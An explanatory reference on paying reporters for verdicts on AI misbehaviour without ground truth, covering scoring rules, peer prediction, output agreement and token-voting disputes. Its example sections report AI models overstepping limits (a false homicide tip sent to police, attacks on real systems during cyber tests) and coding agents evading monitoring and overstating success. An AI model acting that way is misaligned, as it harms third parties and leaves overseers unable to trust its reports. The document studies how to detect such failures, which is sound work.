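# Paying for truthful reports of AI safety failures when no one can check the answer

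## What an evaluation network asks of its reporters, and what cannot be checked

An open evaluation network pays outside reporters, who can be people or AI agents, to find and judge misbehaviour by AI models. A reporter either submits a case, meaning one piece of model behaviour such as a chat transcript or an agent's log, or judges a case that somebody else submitted. Software companies have long paid strangers to find security bugs, but an engineer can usually check a claimed exploit by running it. The network often has no such test for AI misbehaviour. It lacks ground truth, a correct answer from a source that does not depend on the reporters, so it must decide how much to pay for verdicts it cannot check. The main family of rules for doing this, peer prediction, scores a reporter's verdict by its statistical relation to other reporters' verdicts.

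### One false tip, three questions

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its assignment was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One was a police page with a tip form, where the model wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page didn't describe a perpetrator, according to a blog summary, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic disclosed the tip in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

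Judging this case requires deciding whether the behaviour occurred, whether it recurs, and whether it counts as a serious failure.

Nobody disputes that Claude submitted the tip. The police knew nothing of it until Anthropic told them, as the Associated Press reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026). They searched the website's records, found the submission under spam, and confirmed that it had gone no further. So two sets of records, kept by parties with different interests, agree. But Anthropic discovered the tip only on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it. A log can settle whether something happened once someone has read the right part of it, but finding that part can take a lot of reading. In September 2026 Anthropic also published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer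 systems during cybersecurity tests. Its first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents, but missed a batch of transcripts that contained the fourth. A later search covered about 481 million transcripts, and an automatic filter passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for a second review.

Evaluators can measure how often a failure recurs by counting runs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested another model, Claude Mythos 5, on a hacking exercise. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If the runs are independent, the 95% interval is about 11% to 35%, which is wide, but more runs would narrow it.

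When the original run happened only once, engineers can rebuild the situation and replay it. Anthropic did this for one of its four incidents. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of replays, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The replica was a simulation, and the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that it was one, so Anthropic was cautious about applying these rates to the real world. Replays can also correct a judge who has seen only the log and thinks too well of the model. In one incident, an internal research model called off its attack when it realised that the target was real, but when Anthropic re-ran the model from points in that transcript, it usually kept attacking.

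It is harder to establish whether the Philadelphia tip was a serious failure. Anthropic wrote that the cases it disclosed in October "had minimal real-world impact" and rated them well below its earlier security incidents in severity. In a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny, it wrote that the model behind the tip seemed only to be producing example content, without trying to mislead anyone. The police saw no sign of a breach, but still considered it a serious matter for an AI system to pose as a person with knowledge of a homicide. The model's instructions don't settle the question either. As Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, they prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting "anything destructive", but did not rule out submitting forms. It is unclear whether a fabricated homicide tip counts as destructive if a spam filter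 catches it. A thousand replays would measure how often the model sends such tips, but would not resolve the disagreement over how serious they are.

Even one judge with full access can change its mind. In July Anthropic described three of its security incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently taken real targets for part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief, and it called the behaviour misaligned and reckless. Some of this change came from new experiments, so the two verdicts didn't rest on the same evidence. But the case shows that judging a transcript takes a lot of interpretation, and Anthropic itself called its ratings of the transcripts subjective.

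### How people report failures today

The fullest survey of existing channels comes from Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*. They compared 12 reporting systems, run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases among others, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Their vocabulary is useful here:

- A *flaw* is a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system.
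- An *incident* is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or policy violations.
- A *hazard* is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident.

Under these definitions, a test that lets a model fill in forms on live websites is a hazard. The Philadelphia tip is an incident if it broke a policy, but the policy may be implicit, so whoever applies the definition still has to judge how serious the tip is. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that defining a reportable flaw involves normative choices, which other people may dispute.

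They found a patchwork of reporting systems. Developers' channels accept reports only about their own systems. The shortest form, one of OpenAI's, has 7 fields, and the longest, from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Only 3 of the 12 systems let a reporter stay anonymous. Google defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts reports on three of them through its vulnerability programme. Recipients rarely pass reports on, so a researcher whose discovery affects several companies has to file it several times. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know that some of the channels existed. Experts who file reports wanted short forms, but those who receive them wanted enough detail to sort and reproduce the problem.

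The tool that Longpre and colleagues built in response, also called FLARE-AI, has six required fields, and up to thirty for reporters willing to fill in more. It starts with yes-or-no questions (has the flaw already caused harm? could someone with bad intent use it?) and shows later questions only where they apply. Reporters can then send one machine-readable report to many developers, agencies and databases at once.

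All this helps a report get written and reach the right people. The recipient still has to evaluate it, and a developer that receives a report about its own product is judging itself. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic ran the test, found the tip, assessed its severity and published the result. In a statement reproduced in Bot Mutiny, Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for credible third-party verification.

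An open network would also pay people and AI agents who don't work for the developer to judge cases. Several of them would judge the same case, and the network would pay for verdicts of "safe" as well as "failure", because a scheme that pays only for failures gives nobody a reason to say that a case is harmless. But anyone can join an open network, including the people who already flood bug-bounty programmes with worthless submissions.

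### Finding a failure and judging a case

Finding misbehaviour and judging it are different jobs, and a payment rule that works for one may be useless for the other. When a reporter discovers a new kind of misbehaviour, no second reporter has looked at the same transcript, so the network has nothing to compare the finding with. Peer-based payment rules cannot be applied until other reporters judge the same case.

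Before reporters can judge a finding, the network has to record the transcript or log, along with the model, its version, its tools and its instructions. Existing forms often fall short on this. Longpre and colleagues report that developers need the model, the version, the access channel and the location to fix a flaw, but most systems collect only the model's name or leave the rest to free text. Next, the network removes the finder's verdict so that the reporters don't copy it. Then it gives the case to several reporters who work separately, preferably mixed in with ordinary transcripts, because reporters who know that every case comes from someone who found a failure will expect failures everywhere.

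The finder's reward can then depend on the judges' verdicts. Those verdicts are evidence of whether the behaviour is a failure, but they are little evidence of how hard it was to find or whether someone else had already found it, so a network would need a separate bounty for novelty. The rules in the rest of this reference are mainly for paying judges.

### Signals and beliefs

A judge's *signal* is what the judge, human or AI, privately concludes after looking at a case. The *report* is what the judge tells the network. The difficulty is that the two can differ, and the network receives only the report. An honest reporter is a judge whose report matches the signal.

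The signal changes what a reporter believes. A *prior* belief is the probability the reporter gives to something before looking at the case, and a *posterior* belief is the probability afterwards. In the numerical example used throughout, 5% of cases are failures. A careful reporter flags 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the safe cases.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 cases are failures and the other 9,500 are safe. A careful reporter flags 400 of the failures and, by mistake, 475 of the safe cases, for a total of 875 flags, or 8.75% of all cases. A reporter who starts from a prior of 5% and sees a problem should therefore arrive at a posterior of 400/875, or 45.7%. More than half of the flags are wrong, even though the reporter is careful and honest, because safe cases are so much more common. When the reporter sees no problem, the posterior falls to 1.1%, because 100 of the 9,125 unflagged cases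 are failures.

The 5% base rate is an assumption, but not an implausible one. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents and found severe evasion of monitoring and severe overstatement of success, each in around 2% of them. If the base rate were 2%, only about a quarter of the same reporter's flags would fall on real failures. The example also assumes that every case is objectively either a failure or safe. That is already a generous assumption for a case like the Philadelphia tip, and disagreement over what counts as a failure needs separate treatment.

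### Paying for beliefs when the outcome becomes known

If the truth about a case would eventually become known, a network could ask a reporter beforehand for the probability *q* that the case is a failure, then pay according to how well *q* fitted the outcome. The formula that turns *q* and the outcome into pay is called a scoring rule. It is *proper* if stating one's real belief maximises expected pay, and *strictly proper* if every other statement earns less on average.

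An obvious rule fails this test. Suppose a reporter states a probability *q* that the case is a failure, and the network pays *q* dollars if it turns out to be a failure and 1 − *q* dollars if it turns out safe. A reporter who has seen a problem believes the probability of failure is 0.457. Reporting that number earns 0.457 × 0.457 + 0.543 × 0.543, or about 50 cents on average, while reporting that the case is certainly safe earns 54 cents. Expected pay is a straight line in *q*, so the best report is always 0 or 1. Here it is 0, which means the reporter earns the most by hiding the problem.

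The logarithmic score repairs this. It pays ln *q* if the case is a failure and ln(1 − *q*) if it is safe. For a reporter whose real belief is *p*, expected pay is

*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*).

The slope of this expression in *q* is *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). It is zero only at *q* = *p*, positive below that point and negative above it, so expected pay has a single peak at the honest answer. The average loss from stating *q* instead of *p* is

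*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)),

a quantity known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so a network would add a fixed amount to each payment, which does not change which report has the highest expected payment. With three dollars added, a reporter who believes 45.7% and says so expects $2.31. Exaggerating to 90% lowers this to $1.70, and ignoring the signal and repeating the prior of 5% lowers it to $1.60. Because ln *q* falls without limit as *q* approaches zero, a network using this rule would have to bar statements of complete certainty or take a deposit. The argument assumes that the reporter cares about average pay and has no outside stake in the verdict, but an employee of the developer might well have one.

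A payment rule is *incentive compatible* if honest reporting is in each reporter's own interest. When the outcome becomes known, the logarithmic score makes honesty pay best whatever the other reporters do, because each reporter's score doesn't depend on anyone else's report.

A network could use such a score for parts of the Philadelphia case. It could ask reporters whether the police records would contain the tip, or how many times the model would submit one in a hundred replays on a copy of the website. Someone could later check the answer. But no later event reveals whether the tip was a serious failure, so the network has no outcome to score that judgment against.

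### What one reporter can infer about another

The network does have a second reporter's report. But once one reporter's pay depends on what another says, each reporter's best report depends on what the others are saying, so we can't judge whether honesty is the best strategy for one reporter in isolation. The standard tool here is the *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies, one for each participant, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Driving on the left is an equilibrium in Britain, as driving on the right is in France. In a *truthful equilibrium*, everyone reports honestly, and no reporter gains by lying as long as the others are honest. This weaker form of incentive compatibility allows other equilibria to exist too, and these may be dishonest.

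Whether honesty can be an equilibrium depends on what a reporter's signal reveals about a peer's. The standing example assumes that two careful reporters err independently: among the failures, one reporter's miss tells nothing about whether the other will miss too, and likewise for false alarms among the safe cases. (Two AI agents built on the same model would probably break this assumption.) Both reporters then flag a failure with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both flag a safe case with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Over all cases, the chance that both flag is

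0.05 × 0.64 + 0.95 × 0.0025 = 0.0344,

or 3.44%. The same steps with the chances of passing, 0.2 for a failure and 0.95 for a safe case, give 85.94% for both passing. The rest follows by subtraction.

| | Peer flags | Peer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter flags | 3.44% | 5.31% | 8.75% |
| Reporter passes | 5.31% | 85.94% | 91.25% |
| Total | 8.75% | 91.25% | 100% |

The two reporters agree on 89.4% of cases, but nearly all of that agreement comes from passing the same safe cases, so it is weak evidence that either is good at spotting failures. Their flags are better evidence. Each reporter flags 8.75% of cases, so if their flags were independent, both would flag the same case only 0.77% of the time. They do so about four and a half times as often. When both flag a case, it is a real failure 93% of the time, compared with 45.7% for a single flag.

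For a reporter, the relevant number is the chance that a peer will flag the case, given the reporter's own signal. This is 5.31/91.25, or about 6%, after the reporter passes a case, and 3.44/8.75, or about 39%, after the reporter flags one. Seeing a problem therefore raises the chance of a peer's flag well above the initial 8.75%, but a careful reporter who has just flagged a case should still expect, at odds of about three to two, that an equally careful and honest peer has passed it.

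## Paying reporters for agreeing with each other

The simplest way to use a second reporter is to pay both when their reports match. Computer scientists call this rule *output agreement*. Its best-known use is the ESP Game, in which two strangers see the same picture, type words that describe it, and score points when they type the same word. Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, credit the game with labeling more than a hundred million images.

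An evaluation network could apply the same rule to verdicts, paying each reporter a dollar when two verdicts on a case match and nothing when they differ. In the standing example, if everyone else is honest, a reporter who saw a problem has a 39% chance of being matched with a "failure" report. Reporting "failure" therefore earns 39 cents on average, while reporting "safe" earns 61 cents. A reporter who saw no problem expects 94 cents from "safe". Honesty isn't an equilibrium, because "safe" pays better whatever the reporter saw.

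The gain from lying is small at first. A reporter who always says "safe" among honest peers matches them on 91.25% of cases, compared with 89.4% for an honest reporter. But the peers have the same incentive to lie. Once everyone always says "safe", agreement rises to 100%, and the network pays the maximum for no information. This is an *uninformative equilibrium*, in which the reports don't depend on the cases and no single reporter gains by changing. A lone honest reporter would lose a dollar for each case they flagged, and would also have to read the transcripts.

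The problem arises because failures are rare. With equally careful reporters, honest reporting becomes an equilibrium once failures make up about 9% of cases, because a reporter who flags a case can then expect most peers to flag it too. A network could reach that share by filling the queue with suspicious transcripts, but reporters would still earn more if they all said "safe" every time.

The network could also pay more for matching on "failure". In the standing example, if a match on "safe" still pays $1, any sum between about $1.55 and $16 makes honesty an equilibrium. But the right sum depends on the base rate of failures. If only 2% of cases were failures, a match on "failure" would have to pay at least about $3.30, so a network paying $2 would be rewarding reporters for hiding the failures they saw. A larger sum also gives reporters a reason to flag everything. At $5, two honest reporters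 earn an average of $1.03 each per case, while two who flag every case earn $5 each.

### What agreement does elicit

Waggoner and Chen show that output agreement has an equilibrium in which both players give the correct answer according to their *common knowledge*, which means what both know, both know that both know, and so on. In this equilibrium, each player does strictly worse by answering differently, and the designer needs no information about the players. This helps explain why the ESP Game succeeded, since anyone shown a picture of a dog can assume that the other player sees a dog too.

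Paying for agreement discourages people from reporting specialised knowledge. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a player who recognises an Iberian lynx but does better to type "lynx" because they doubt that others will recognise it.

In the running example, the two reporters have almost no common knowledge about any particular case. Neither can rule out either signal for the other, so their common knowledge is limited to the base rate and the usual error rates. Given only those rates, the most likely verdict is always "safe". Waggoner and Chen's theorem holds here, but the answer it gives is useless because it is the same whether or not the case is safe.

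Reporters can even agree on a verdict that both know to be false, as in this example adapted from Waggoner and Chen. Suppose a case is safe with probability 40%, a subtle failure with probability 35%, and a glaring failure with probability 25%. Ana recognises every failure but can't tell which ones are glaring. Ben recognises only the glaring ones. When Ben sees no failure, the case is more likely safe than not (53%), so if he is honest he says "safe". When Ana sees a failure, there is a 58% chance that it is subtle and that Ben will say "safe", so she says "safe" to match him. Ana therefore says "safe" about every case, and Ben is better off saying it too, even when he sees a glaring failure. As a result, in the 25% of cases with a glaring failure, both report that the model was safe although both know it failed.

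Waggoner and Chen start from honest reports and ask where rational players end up if each keeps working out the best reply to the other. They don't claim that real people reason this way. The result changes when reporters give probabilities instead of verdicts. If the network pays according to the squared distance between two probability estimates, the same reasoning leads to the average based on common knowledge. In the running example, both reporters would put the probability of failure at 5% for every case.

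Real reporters may be more honest than this theory predicts, because people tend to overestimate how many others share their opinion. Lehmann notes that this bias, the false-consensus effect, can make output agreement work better. A reporter who thinks a case should be flagged, and wrongly believes that most peers will flag it too, has a reason to flag it. A network could rely on this only if its reporters never learned how often their flags match.

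Other payment rules share this difficulty. Waggoner and Chen prove that no payment rule can make truthful reports strictly the best reply for every possible pattern of information among the reporters, unless the payments take that pattern into account. Their proof uses the case of one expert among people who know nothing about the case being reported. The others' reports are the same whatever the expert sees, so her best-paying report is too, and in some situations it is untrue. A flat fee removes the reason to lie but gives no reason to tell the truth. Waggoner and Chen also prove that an uninformative equilibrium exists whenever reporters choose from a finite list of reports, such as "safe" and "failure". To create strict incentives for honesty, a network therefore has to know or assume something about its reporters, as in the calculation of the larger payment for matching on "failure".

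Choosing the reporters carefully helps, since common knowledge depends on the group. A subtle failure may be obvious to every security engineer on a panel, and each may know that it is obvious to the others. But reporters in an open network may not have that much in common.

### Voting with tokens

Many blockchain networks use output agreement on a larger scale. Participants deposit tokens, vote on an answer, and earn more when their vote is close to the group's answer. The designers draw on the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that people who need to coordinate without talking tend to pick an option that stands out, now called a *Schelling point*. They hope the truth will stand out. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, says such votes often work for this reason. But other answers can stand out, such as last month's ruling, the developer's own statement, or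 "safe".

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InfiCoEvalChain*, apply the idea to AI evaluation. Their network, CoEvalChain, pays independent evaluators to measure how well language models do on benchmarks. A round goes as follows:

1. Evaluators deposit tokens, called a stake, to take part, which also makes fake accounts more expensive. The network selects evaluators by reputation and variety of background, then gives them overlapping parts of the benchmark with the same mix of easy and hard questions.
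2. Each evaluator runs the model and obtains a score. In the *commit* phase, the evaluator publishes only a hash of the score combined with a random number. A hash is a digital fingerprint that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.
3. In the *reveal* phase, evaluators publish their scores and random numbers. Software recomputes each hash and rejects any score that doesn't fit.
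4. The network takes the median score *M* and the median distance of the scores from *M*. It multiplies that distance by a constant between 1 and 1.5 to get a tolerance *σ*.
5. An evaluator with score *s* receives the weight exp(−(*s* − *M*)²/2*σ*²), a bell curve centred on the median.
6. The network divides a fixed pool of 100 tokens in proportion to the weights.

Suppose five evaluators report 82, 84, 85, 86 and 95. The median is 85 and the median distance from it is 1. With the constant set to 1, they receive about 0.5, 27, 45, 27 and 0 tokens. The evaluator who reported 95 gets nothing, even if 95 is the correct score and the other four made the same mistake.

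The formula doesn't work for yes-or-no verdicts. If more than half the reporters agree, the median distance is zero, and the bell curve requires dividing by it. The natural fix is to split the pool among the majority. Suppose there are five careful reporters from the standing example, and one has flagged a case. If the other four are honest, that reporter expects about 11 tokens for reporting "failure" and 14 for reporting "safe". The rule therefore pays reporters to hide a flag, as it does with two reporters.

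Yang and colleagues mainly measured how much scores vary. When they ran one model ten times on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, its scores had an average standard deviation of 1.67 points. The standard deviation among the top ten models on the official leaderboard was only 0.91. They report that their network cuts the variation between runs to 0.28, but each of the network's scores is an average of ten results, while the scores it is compared with come from single runs. Averaging ten independent runs would cut 1.67 to about 0.53 without any blockchain or payments.

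A steadier score isn't necessarily more accurate, either. On LiveCodeBench, another programming test, the model Qwen-3-14B averaged 43.5 in the decentralised runs and 54.7 in the ordinary ones. The decentralised scores varied much less, but the 11-point gap means at least one method is substantially inaccurate as a measure of the model under standard conditions.

The experiments don't test the incentives. Yang and colleagues calculated that most evaluators would have earned between 7.5 and 14 tokens, while about 3% would have earned almost nothing. The formula was probably penalising honest runs with unusual settings or bad luck, since they describe no evaluators who tried to cheat, but they present the low payments as successful detection of outliers. Nobody in the experiment could raise their pay by skipping the benchmark and submitting a score from a public leaderboard, which a strategic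 evaluator would try first.

Benchmark scores are also easy to agree on. A programming test runs the model's code and counts how many problems it solves, so two evaluators who do the work will get similar numbers. People judging a case like the Philadelphia tip may disagree even if they all read the log carefully.

Committing before revealing does solve one problem, which is that copying takes less work than evaluating. Bittensor is a network that pays people whose computers do AI work. Participants called validators score the work, and they earn more when their scores, called weights, are close to the consensus. When everyone could see the weights immediately, a validator could copy the consensus without evaluating anything. Bittensor's developers then let validators submit hidden weights that are revealed only after a delay, so copiers have only old weights to work from. This hurts copiers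 only if the right weights change during the delay. If the same computers keep doing the best work, the old weights are still a good guess.

New safety cases would be harder to copy, because no old verdicts on them exist. But a reporter doesn't need to copy anyone when "safe" matches an honest peer 91% of the time. (The random number in the commitment matters here too. With only two possible verdicts, anyone could compute both hashes and see which one a reporter had published.)

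### When the vote decides what is true

The largest test of settlement by token vote comes from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events by buying shares that pay out if, for example, a country signs a treaty. When it is disputed whether the event happened, Polymarket leaves the decision to a vote by the token holders of UMA, a separate project.

Anyone could propose an answer to the questions at issue in 2025 by posting a $750 bond (cryptonewz, 2025). *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes the rest of the process. An answer stands if nobody challenges it within a set period of two hours to two days. Disputes can go to a vote, in which token holders commit to their votes before revealing them, and UMA takes part of the stake of those who voted incorrectly. But Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Oracle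 Is Not Enough* that once the vote is final, the winning answer is correct by definition. A voter who is right about the world but in the minority therefore still loses part of their stake.

Most questions never get that far. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposed answers, or about 1%. More than half of the challenges that Liu and colleagues studied concerned answers simply proposed too early. As the theory predicts, agreement settles questions easily when the answer is plain to everyone, but problems arise in the remaining disputes.

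In March 2025, users traded about $7 million in a Polymarket market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. It settled as "yes" on 25 March, although the two countries had not reached a qualifying agreement. Many users suspected that a "whale", a large holder of UMA tokens, had swung the vote. Polymarket acknowledged that the market had settled too soon, according to cryptonewz, but said this was not a "market failure" and refused refunds.

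Digital Money Box's *Polymarket faces scrutiny over $7M Ukraine mineral deal bet* quotes a pseudonymous Polymarket user, Tenadome, who offered a different explanation. On this account, nobody attacked the vote, and the large holders who vote in every dispute ignored a clarification of the rules because they wanted their rewards and feared the penalty for ending up in the minority. The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. But Tenadome's is more worrying for an evaluation network, because it requires no attacker, only voters who each expect the others to say "yes".

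The dispute over Volodymyr Zelensky's clothes was about the meaning of "suit". A market asked whether the Ukrainian president would wear one between 22 May and 30 June 2025, and he attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, but others objected that the pieces didn't match or that he wore no tie (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026, *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*). UMA's token holders voted three times, and "no" won 92.74%, 93.76% and 93.25% of the voting power, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. The market settled as "no" on 8 July after $242 million in trades.

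The 93% vote is weaker evidence than it looks, because voters would produce the same result whether they honestly thought the outfit wasn't a suit or merely expected the rest to vote "no". They had good reason to expect that. An earlier market about a Zelensky suit had also settled as "no", and someone in the new dispute cited it as a precedent, DL News reported. Prices also favored "no", and "yes" shares never rose above 20 cents in the final stretch, according to Polymarket Guide. Voters can see precedents and prices even when ballots are secret.

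The losing traders complained that a few large holders controlled the outcome. Hart Lambur, UMA's co-founder, rejected the claims of manipulation, but the critics had a point about scale. All UMA tokens were worth about $95 million, and the ten largest voters held tokens equal to about 30% of the usual turnout, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. The $242 million in trades overstates what a manipulator could have won, because the same shares can be traded many times. Still, the possible winnings from a false verdict have no fixed relation to the value of the tokens that are supposed to guarantee a true one.

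Later figures suggest that voters often have money at stake in the result. A Wall Street Journal analysis, summarised in Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the outcome. These figures cast doubt on Tenadome's claim that the regular voters don't trade on Polymarket. Lambur told DL News that people with large positions in ambiguous markets "are generally treated with suspicion". An evaluation network would face the same conflict if a developer's employees or investors voted on its models, even without an outside bribe.

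Ambiguous questions have continued to arise. In April 2026, UMA votes settled 230 Polymarket contracts with more than $1 billion in trades, up from 79 six months earlier, according to Outlook Money's *How nine crypto wallets influence billion dollar Polymarket disputes*. Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that traders in a $345 million market on peace with Iran were arguing in June over whether an interim agreement counted as a "permanent" end to hostilities.

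Wen and colleagues tested whether language models could do the voters' job. They gave five models access to web search, told them to use only information from before each vote, and asked them to settle 259 past disputes. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, matched UMA's final decision in 232, or 90%. Because the study took UMA's decisions as the correct answers, this figure measures how often the model agreed with the voters, not how often it was right. A voter could therefore use a language model to predict the majority and collect most of the rewards.

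UMA has since added a contract that can restrict who may propose answers, according to Nechepurenko. That could prevent some premature proposals, but it doesn't change how token holders vote. Liu and colleagues suggest going further by letting anyone who thinks a vote went wrong put up a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer, who could take the stake of those who voted for a wrong answer. This would have helped with the minerals deal, because a reviewer could have checked whether Ukraine had agreed to anything. For the suit, the reviewer would have had to decide what counts as a suit, and some voters would have lost their stake for reading the word differently.

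## Paying for how well one report predicts another

Output agreement rewards reporters for hiding rare failures. To avoid this, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed paying for prediction instead. Under their rule, the original form of peer prediction, a reporter earns more when their verdict helps to forecast what another reporter will say. It works like this:

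1. Each reporter tells the network "failure" or "safe" without seeing the other verdicts.
2. The network picks another reporter on the same case as the peer.
3. From the base rate and the usual error rates, the network works out how likely the peer is to say "failure", given what the reporter said. In the standing example, the chance is 39.3% if the reporter said "failure" and 5.8% if the reporter said "safe".
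4. The network scores this forecast against the peer's actual verdict, using a strictly proper scoring rule.

The reporter never has to state a probability or calculate anything. With the logarithmic score, the reporter receives the logarithm of the probability that the network's forecast gave to the peer's actual verdict. There are four possible results:

| | Peer says "failure" | Peer says "safe" |
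|---|---|---|
| Reporter says "failure" | −0.934 | −0.499 |
| Reporter says "safe" | −2.844 | −0.060 |

Adding three dollars to each would turn them into payments between 16 cents and $2.94.

Suppose that all the other reporters are honest. A reporter who has seen a problem expects the peer to say "failure" with probability 0.393. Saying "failure" therefore earns

0.393 × (−0.934) + 0.607 × (−0.499) = −0.67

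on average, while saying "safe" earns

0.393 × (−2.844) + 0.607 × (−0.060) = −1.15.

A reporter who has seen no problem expects −0.22 from reporting "safe" and −0.52 from reporting "failure". Honest reporting pays better in both situations, so it is an equilibrium.

A reporter who says "failure" scores better when the peer disagrees, because the network then forecasts only a 39% chance that the peer will say "failure" too. The incentive comes from the difference between the two rows of the table. If the peer says "failure", the reporter gains 1.91 by having said "failure" rather than "safe". If the peer says "safe", the reporter gains 0.44 by having said "safe" rather than "failure". These are the same incentives as paying about $4.35 for a match on "failure" and $1 for a match on "safe", which is well inside the range of $1.55 to $16 that makes honesty an equilibrium under output agreement.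 So with two verdicts, peer prediction is a way to find a suitable ratio between the two payments. It also works when reporters choose among more than two answers, where guessing the right payments would be much harder.

Honesty remains the best reply if every score is multiplied by the same positive number. Miller and colleagues use this to make careful work worth the effort and to outweigh conflicts of interest, but the payments can get large. Suppose an employee of the developer privately gains $100 by saying "safe". For an employee who has seen a problem, honesty is worth only 0.48 more than lying, so the network would have to multiply the scores by about 207. The highest and lowest payments for judging a single case would then differ by more than $570.

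### What everyone has to know

The method needs a reporter's signal to carry information about the peer's signal, a condition that Miller and colleagues call *stochastic relevance*. If it carries none, the network makes the same forecast after "failure" as after "safe", and the reporter earns the same whatever they say. Miller and colleagues show that when different kinds of product produce different experiences, this could happen only by coincidence. But signals can meet the condition without being about the right thing; for example, two AI agents that share a blind spot can predict each other very well.

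The method also needs a *common prior*, meaning that all the reporters start with the same beliefs about the base rate and the error rates, and that the network knows these beliefs. Small mistakes about these rates do little harm. With the payments in the table, a reporter earns more on average by saying "failure" whenever they think the peer has more than about a 19% chance of saying it. If the error rates are right, honesty therefore remains an equilibrium for any base rate between about 1.4% and 51%. Below 1.4%, reporters who know the true rate would hide the failures they see.

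Knowledge about a particular case is a bigger problem. Suppose a security engineer spots a subtle failure and thinks only one peer in ten would notice it. Ten percent is below the threshold, so the engineer expects to be paid more for saying "safe". The network would lose the reports that are hardest to get from anyone else. Miller and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an economist on a review panel can guess what the computer scientists will think of a proposal. They suggest asking separately about anything that would help to predict the next report. An evaluation network could ask whether the case is a failure and how easy the failure is to notice, then use both answers in its forecast.

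Someone also has to supply the rates. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating them from past ratings, but Witkowski and Parkes point out in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* that this is circular. The network can learn the true rates from people's reports only if they were already reporting honestly, in which case it wouldn't need the method. A network could avoid this problem by paying a smaller group of trusted judges to label a sample of cases, though it would have to repeat the labeling as models and reporters changed.

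Reporters who dislike risk may prefer a safer payment to one that is higher on average. Miller and colleagues suggest paying in lottery tickets, so that a better score means a higher chance of winning a fixed prize. They also worry that people won't believe honesty pays, since an honest reporter will sometimes get a bad score by chance. Few reporters will check the proof that it does, so Miller and colleagues recommend having outside experts or auditors check it. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 rules for paying without ground truth and does not yet recommend using them in practice, partly because most are too complicated to explain to the people being paid.

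### Everyone can earn more by lying

Honest reporters in the standing example average −0.26 per case. If they all say "safe" every time, they average −0.06. With three dollars added per case, they earn an average of $2.74 for reading the transcripts and reporting honestly, and $2.94 for ignoring the transcripts.

"Always safe" is also an equilibrium, because a reporter whose peers all say "safe" would get −0.50 by saying "failure". Always saying "safe" pays well because the rule rewards accurate forecasts, and people who always give the same answer are easy to forecast. After a "safe" report, the network forecasts a 94% probability that the peer will also say "safe", and the peer always does. "Always failure" is also an equilibrium, but it pays only −0.93.

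*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) works out all the equilibria when there are two possible verdicts. There are always between seven and nine, and in each one all the reporters use the same strategy. The standing example has seven: honesty, the two constant answers, and four in which reporters partly choose at random. In one of these four, reporters flag 48% of the problems they see and nothing else. Each of them then thinks a peer has just under a 19% chance of flagging the same case, so both verdicts pay the same.

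Reporters don't necessarily end up in the best-paid equilibrium, since they may never discuss their strategies and many may prefer to tell the truth. But anyone who learns that constant answers pay more has a reason to tell the others. In one experiment that Kong and colleagues cite, people were honest less often under peer prediction than when they were paid a flat fee.

A network could also subtract one reporter's score from another's pay. Miller and colleagues describe how to do this with three or more reporters, so that the payments always add up to zero and nobody can change the amount subtracted from their own pay. Reporters as a group then neither gain nor lose money by all saying "safe", but they still avoid the work of reading. The network would also have to add a fee, since honest reporters would otherwise earn nothing on average.

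### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian Truth Serum* (2004) does not require the network to know the prior, but the reporters must still share one. Each reporter gives a verdict and also predicts what share of the others will say "failure". A verdict scores well if it is more common than the reporters predicted.

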